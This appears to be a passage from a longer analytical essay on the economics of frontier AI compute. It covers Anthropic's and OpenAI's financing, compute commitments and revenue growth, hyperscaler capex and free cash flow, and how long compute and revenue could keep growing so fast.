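Five data center projects borrowed $15.2 billion to build 1.43 gigawatts of capacity. The operator Fluidstack rents the buildings and leases the capacity to Anthropic, and Google covers part of the loss if Fluidstack stops paying. The debt for one site, Lake Mariner, still pays 7.75% interest, which Hutcheson attributes partly to possible construction delays and limits on Google's support.

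The timing of these deals is the best evidence for Hutcheson's conclusion that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute growth. Investors arranged much of the financing in early 2026, before Anthropic's revenue jumped. If the lease payments repay all $34.5 billion over five years at about 6% interest, they come to roughly $8 billion a year, almost as much as Anthropic's annualized revenue at the end of 2025.

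But the case is weaker evidence that investors will lend to AI developers on the developers' own credit. Only $4.5 billion of the debt, about 9%, came without a supplier's support. The backstops move risk to Broadcom and Google, which depend partly on the same market. If demand for AI fell far enough for Anthropic to default, the used chips would sell for less, and Broadcom's own sales would probably fall just when investors needed Broadcom to pay.

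It is also unclear how far the arrangement can grow. Broadcom and its financial partners want to support more than 20 gigawatts this way through 2028. At roughly the first deal's price per gigawatt, that would take almost $700 billion of debt, about $600 billion of it with a backstop. Broadcom's willingness to risk $29 billion is weak evidence that suppliers would risk twenty times as much.

### Commitments that remain if sales slow

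Published totals for Anthropic's compute commitments range from $518 billion to $895 billion, mainly because they come from different dates and count different contracts.

| Source of the total | Total | What it counts | Fixed part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft filing, reported in September 2026 | $518 billion | Deals with six partners | About 80%, or $414 billion |
| Filing of October 26 | $630 billion | Seven infrastructure contracts | 70%, or $441 billion |
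| Amendment of November 2 | $895.4 billion | All purchase commitments and leases, including those signed after September 30 | No figure reported |

The fixed part, which Anthropic must pay whether or not it uses the capacity, grew by only about $27 billion between the first two totals, while the overall figure grew by $112 billion. Some commitments are flexible. According to the draft filing, Anthropic could cancel most of an $84.5 billion arrangement with xAI at 90 days' notice. The jump to $895.4 billion is probably due in large part to the broader definition, since Mowshowitz had already put the October commitments at roughly $800 billion.

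OpenAI's $50 billion covers a single year, so it can't be compared with any of these totals for Anthropic's contracts, which run for many years. Friar says OpenAI limits its exposure by committing money in stages as demand appears.

The risk for Anthropic is that its compute payments are fixed while many of its largest customers have no long-term contract, as Almazora reports. Spread over ten years, the $441 billion averages $44 billion a year. Anthropic could afford that if its revenue stayed at the October run rate of $81 billion, but if revenue halved, it would not cover even the fixed compute bill. If much of the remaining $895.4 billion is also fixed, a smaller fall in revenue would cause a shortfall.

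### Raising money from shareholders

Anthropic has a large cushion against such a fall. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. In November it raised $91.6 billion by selling shares to the public and another $26.0 billion from seven companies, including Broadcom, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA (Anthropic, 2026). (Landymore's figure of $81 billion matches the public sale before the banks used their option to buy more shares.) These sums total about $264 billion before fees, or 60% of the $441 billion in fixed commitments.

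The public sale is stronger evidence of investor confidence than the private one. Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each, above the $70 to $78 it had proposed days earlier in *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Most of the seven companies in the private sale are suppliers that will get some of their money back when Anthropic pays them for chips and cloud services. Broadcom and Google are now suppliers, shareholders and providers of backstops, so a bad year for Anthropic would hurt them in all three roles.

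OpenAI is finding it harder to raise money. In November it was seeking funds at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and had put off any public listing until 2027, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). By early December it was struggling to complete a $20 billion round, even after lowering its target, according to a Financial Times report that Landymore cites. That amount would cover less than two quarters of adjusted operating losses at the current rate, although operating losses are not the same as cash spent. Hutcheson's conclusion therefore looks right for Anthropic but doubtful for OpenAI. If OpenAI's revenue stays flat and investors keep hesitating, it may have to slow its compute spending.

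## How long revenue and investment could keep growing this fast

Few companies have grown as fast as the fourth premise requires. In October 2025, Greg Burnham of Epoch AI found four US companies that had gone from under $1 billion in annual revenue to over $10 billion in three years. Only seven US companies in the past fifty years went from $10 billion to $100 billion within a decade, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI needs new scaling laws*. Tesla and Meta were the fastest, at seven years, and Google took ten. Moderna and Cheniere Energy reached $10 billion quickly but have yet to pass $40 billion. OpenAI was reportedly planning to go from $13 billion in 2025 to $100 billion in 2028 or 2029.

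Anthropic has since beaten the first of these precedents and may soon beat the second. Burnham's comparison uses annual revenue, and by that measure Anthropic made $0.4 billion in 2024, $4.6 billion in 2025 and $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026. It went from under $1 billion to over $10 billion in two years instead of three. Measured by run rate, the step from $10 billion to $100 billion may take only about a year, since Anthropic's run rate rose from $9 billion to $81 billion in ten months. Its annual revenue will probably be a little over $50 billion in 2026, and would pass $100 billion in 2027 if its run rate that year averaged 23% more than in October 2026.

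OpenAI's plan also looks less extreme than it did, even after the flat autumn. If its 2026 revenue is about $34 billion, it needs to grow 72% a year to reach $100 billion in 2028, or 43% a year to reach it in 2029.

People who forecast AI revenue in 2025 mostly expected growth to slow sooner than it did. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared what happened with several forecasts, including those of superforecasters, who have very good records at predicting world events. The forecasting company FutureSearch (2025) made another forecast when OpenAI's revenue run rate was about $8 billion.

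| Forecast of annualized revenue | Predicted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters: OpenAI and Anthropic combined, end of 2026 | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| *AI 2027*: largest AI company, September 2026 | $38 billion | Anthropic at $65–71 billion |
| FutureSearch: OpenAI, mid-2027 | $39 billion | Over $40 billion in August 2026 |
| Todd: frontier revenue, end of 2026 | $225 billion | About $131 billion at the end of October 2026 |

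FutureSearch's forecast was cautious but not badly wrong, since its 80% range was $11–70 billion. In an interview in Gradient Flow's *OpenAI's $125B Claim*, FutureSearch also called OpenAI's target of $125 billion in revenue for 2029 "highly implausible in practice". At the time, OpenAI had to double its revenue every year for five years to reach that target. From $34 billion in 2026, it needs to grow about 54% a year.

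These misses are weaker evidence for continued growth than they look, because much of the pattern comes from one surprise, Anthropic's revenue. It accounts for most of the combined revenue that the superforecasters failed to foresee. Todd's forecast, the only one in the table based on something like the 2026 boom, will almost certainly be too high.

### One burst of growth or several

You and Bye offer two interpretations of that boom. The first is that it was a single burst. Coding agents became good enough to pay for around the release of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, and programmers rushed to adopt them. OpenAI had a similar boom after launching ChatGPT, before its growth slowed to a rough tripling in 2024. If coding agents follow the same path, annual growth will fall from 3x to 2x, then to 50%, and eventually to the 20–30% of a mature technology company.

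On the second reading, each step in capability opens a new market. Adoption of any one product follows an S-curve, which starts slowly, rises steeply and levels off, but a new curve can begin before the last one flattens. The next curves might come from agents that can take on large projects, or from automating office work outside programming.

Under both readings, a lull follows a burst of growth, so a slow quarter or two cannot show which is right. When much better models arrive, they will mostly move customers from one developer to another if the market is saturating. If capability opens new markets, total revenue should jump again, and much of the increase should come from customers who were not paying for coding agents.

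New markets alone would not keep revenue tripling, though. If a market worth $100 billion a year opened every year, annual revenue would rise from $100 billion to $200 billion, $300 billion and then $400 billion, and growth would fall from 100% to 50% to 33%. For revenue to triple every year, each new market has to be about three times as large as the one before. OpenAI and Anthropic added about $100 billion to their combined run rate in the first ten months of 2026. To triple again from $131 billion, they would have to add $262 billion in twelve months.

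OpenAI's flat autumn could be an early sign of saturation, but could also come from a weak model or customers leaving for a rival. There is some evidence for the last two explanations. One early tester quoted by Forlini disliked parts of GPT-6.2 and preferred Anthropic's Opus 5.5 for coding. Google's Neon model was also winning users, but it came out in late November, too late to explain October.

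In August and September, OpenAI's run rate rose by roughly $10 billion and Anthropic's by about $6 billion. In October, OpenAI's was flat and Anthropic's rose by about $10 billion. Their combined run rate grew at an annual pace of about 2.3x in the first period and 2.6x in the second, but the figures are too rough for that difference to be meaningful. Overall demand therefore kept growing when OpenAI stalled, so the cause of the stall was probably specific to OpenAI.

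Even so, revenue growth across the market as a whole has slowed. You and Bye note that the two companies nearly doubled their combined run rate in the first quarter of 2026, to about $55 billion, and then took about four months to double it again. Those are annual growth rates of about 11x and then 7x, and the rate since the summer has been roughly 2.5x. The exact rates are uncertain, but the decline is too large to be only noise. It is consistent with a burst of growth that is wearing off, and it is unclear whether another will follow.

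Revenue growth could also slow if developers decide not to sell their best models. On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, and had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. If a company withholds a model that could open a new market, its revenue may flatten while demand is still strong.

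### The size of the world economy

Even a long series of new markets has to end somewhere. If revenue starts at *R* and grows by a factor *g* each year, the time it takes to reach the size of the world economy, *W*, is

*t* = ln(*W*/*R*) / ln *g*

With *R* at $100 billion, *W* at $100 trillion and *g* at 3, this gives 6.3 years, which matches You and Bye's figure of about six. The result is not very sensitive to the inputs. Doubling *W* adds about seven months. If growth were 2.5x a year, the companies would take seven and a half years, and at 2x a year they would take ten.

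According to You and Bye, this is a very naive calculation and not a reasonable forecast. Revenue also differs from economic output, which counts only the value that each company adds, while an AI developer's revenue includes what it pays others for chips and electricity. But under any definition, tripling could continue for at most a few more years.

Growth would reach a tighter limit earlier, in less than four years, when on You and Bye's estimate the companies' revenue would equal a full year's growth in the world economy. After that, revenue could triple again only if customers cut other spending by trillions of dollars, or if AI made the whole economy grow much faster. Revenue therefore can't keep tripling into the mid-2030s in anything like today's economy. But this limit gives no reason to expect a slowdown at $300 billion rather than at $3 trillion, and that difference is most of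 what matters to an investor deciding whether to pay for the next data center.

### The supply of compute

Investment will probably reach a limit before revenue does, as Josh You argues in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, to the equivalent of about 1.7 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, while the world's stock of AI computing power only tripled in 2025. OpenAI could grow faster than the total because it used only a small share of it. At the end of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic together probably had 15–20% of the AI computing power in operation. Much of the rest ran other companies' models, or the recommender systems that choose posts and advertisements on sites such as Instagram.

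A company can't gain share forever. If the two start with 20% and grow a third faster than the total (4x a year against 3x), then after *t* years

share = 20% × (4/3)^*t*

The share doubles from 20% to 40% in 2.4 years and reaches 80% in 4.8. Starting from 15% instead would add about a year. Google, Meta and xAI also want more compute, which would shorten the time.

Supply has also grown more slowly than the 3x in this example. Josh You estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024. In 2023 it grew about sixfold, according to Epoch AI, which also sees hints of a further slowdown, though these are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before sales of Nvidia's next chip, Rubin. If the total grows 2.5x a year and the two developers keep growing 4x, their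 share would rise 1.6x a year, going from 20% to 80% in just under three years, or by late 2028.

Gaining share also gets more expensive, since the developers have to outbid the chips' current users. The price of renting a chip for an hour rose about 30% in early 2026, and You thinks OpenAI and Anthropic are the most likely cause.

Once the two developers have most of the world's compute, their compute can grow only as fast as the world's total. Better chips would provide part of that growth. Epoch AI's Venkat Somala estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023. At that rate, quadrupling the world's computing power each year would require spending to grow by a factor of 4/1.49, or about 2.7, a year. Total capital expenditure (capex) on AI was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026. Growing at 2.7x a year, it would reach $2.7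 trillion after one year, $7 trillion after two and $19 trillion after three, which is more than a sixth of today's world economy. Josh You concludes that such growth would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

### Whether the cloud companies can keep spending

Actual capex growth is well below 2.7x a year, and it already strains the companies that pay for it. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute from hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies. In June 2026, Epoch AI found that the combined capex of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was growing about 70% a year, while their operating cash flow was growing only 23%. With chips improving 49% a year, 70% more spending buys 2.5x the computing power, which matches the growth in You's chip sales data. On those trends, capex would overtake operating cash flow around the third quarter of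 2026, leaving the five companies with no cash after capex.

The forecast was about right for the group but too optimistic for two of its members. The free cash flow figures below come from *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (王, 2026), a report by the Chinese outlet Yicai.

| Company | When capex would overtake cash flow, on trend | Free cash flow, third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Mid-2026 | −$33.5 billion |
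| Alphabet | First quarter of 2027 | −$9.1 billion |
| Meta | Third quarter of 2027 | −$2.1 billion |
| Microsoft | Third quarter of 2028 | +$18.6 billion |

Together these four were about $26 billion short. Oracle had fallen short before June, and Advisor Perspectives (2026) dates the shortfall for all five to the second quarter. Alphabet temporarily increased the shortfall by paying a $5.2 billion European fine and building up an inventory of chips to sell, while Microsoft temporarily reduced it by spending less than planned because suppliers delivered capacity late. Over twelve months the four still had $62 billion of free cash flow, 70% less than a year before (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*). They expect to spend $720–740 billion in 2026, and Fitzgerald thinks $1 trillion is likely in 2027.

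None of the five companies is close to running out of money. All five were profitable in June, because companies spread the cost of a chip over its working life when they calculate profit. Meta still has more than $82 billion in cash and securities (Phillips, 2026, *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*). But further growth in capex now depends on outside financing. Reuters figures in The Next Web (2026) put the companies' capex about $534 billion higher in 2027 than in 2025, and their operating cash flow only about $340 billion higher. They are turning to debt, share sales and leases to cover the difference (FactSet, 2026). The ratings agency S&P, which includes SpaceX in its group, expects free cash flow to stay negative in 2027 and to recover only by 2029.

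Shareholders have begun to object. Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% after its October results, the worst day in the company's history, according to *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026). Slower search growth was part of the reason. Microsoft, which still had cash left over, rose about 4%.

The sceptics' best argument is that all this spending far exceeds what customers pay for AI. The newsletter Exponential View put the generative AI industry's revenue at about $175 billion a year in June 2026 and close to $200 billion by August. Capex is about five times that. Dubach's *AI Capex Arms Race* likens the build-out to a leveraged buyout, in which a buyer borrows heavily and relies on the purchase to repay the debt. The bet fails if the returns come too late or borrowing becomes more expensive. Chips also age quickly, so a data center may have to cut its prices before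 it has paid for itself.

Alphabet says that about 65% of its technical spending goes on servers and networking equipment, which generally last six years, and the rest on data centers, which last seven to forty. If $1 trillion of AI capex is split the same way, one year's spending adds roughly $120–160 billion to the annual costs that revenue must cover. That is most of today's generative AI revenue, and it excludes electricity, staff and research. If capex stays at $1 trillion a year for six years, servers and networking equipment alone will cost about $650 billion a year.

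Part of the reply is that the comparison is unfair, because it sets one year's revenue against equipment that will earn money for several years. Some of that equipment runs advertising systems and ordinary cloud services, which already make money. Demand is also strong. Amazon's cloud revenue grew 39% in the year to the third quarter, Microsoft's Azure 48% and Google's cloud 103%. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, told analysts in October, "We still have demand that exceeds supply." *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) finds that demand is growing faster than supply. Use of tokens, the chunks of text that models read and write, appears to be growing about 10x a year, while Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) puts growth in the number of tokens the world's chips could process at 3–4x a year.

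This is good evidence that the chips are not sitting idle, but weaker evidence that they will earn back their cost. Token use has grown much faster than revenue because prices have fallen, and some of the cloud companies' demand comes from AI developers who pay with investors' money. Whether the chips earn back their cost depends mainly on how fast revenue grows. If generative AI revenue doubled for three more years, it would reach $1.6 trillion and easily cover the $650 billion. If it grew 30% a year, it would take six years to reach $970 billion, leaving about $320 billion for buildings, electricity, staff, research and interest. Investment can therefore continue after revenue stops tripling, but probably not if growth soon falls to the rate of a mature technology company.

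### Progress on a slower budget

If investors lose patience, total computing power will still grow. Suppose that spending on chips stopped rising after several years in which the computing power sold grew 2.5x a year. The same spending would still buy 49% more computing power each year, and nearly all the old chips would still be running. Total computing power would grow about 1.9x in the first year, 1.7x in the second and 1.6x in the third. If hyperscalers instead let capex rise with their operating cash flow, at 23% a year, the amount of computing power bought each year would grow about 1.8x annually.

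Scaling would be much slower than Epoch AI's forecast for 2030 assumes. A thousandfold increase in training compute takes five years at 4x a year and almost fifteen at 1.6x, although developers could offset some of the slowdown by giving training a larger share of their chips. Models would also keep improving in other ways. You sees no reason to expect a "wall", because researchers can go on training new models with a fixed amount of compute. Newer chips can also be better suited to the work than their raw speed suggests. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6x in a year, while its computing power grew only 2.6x.
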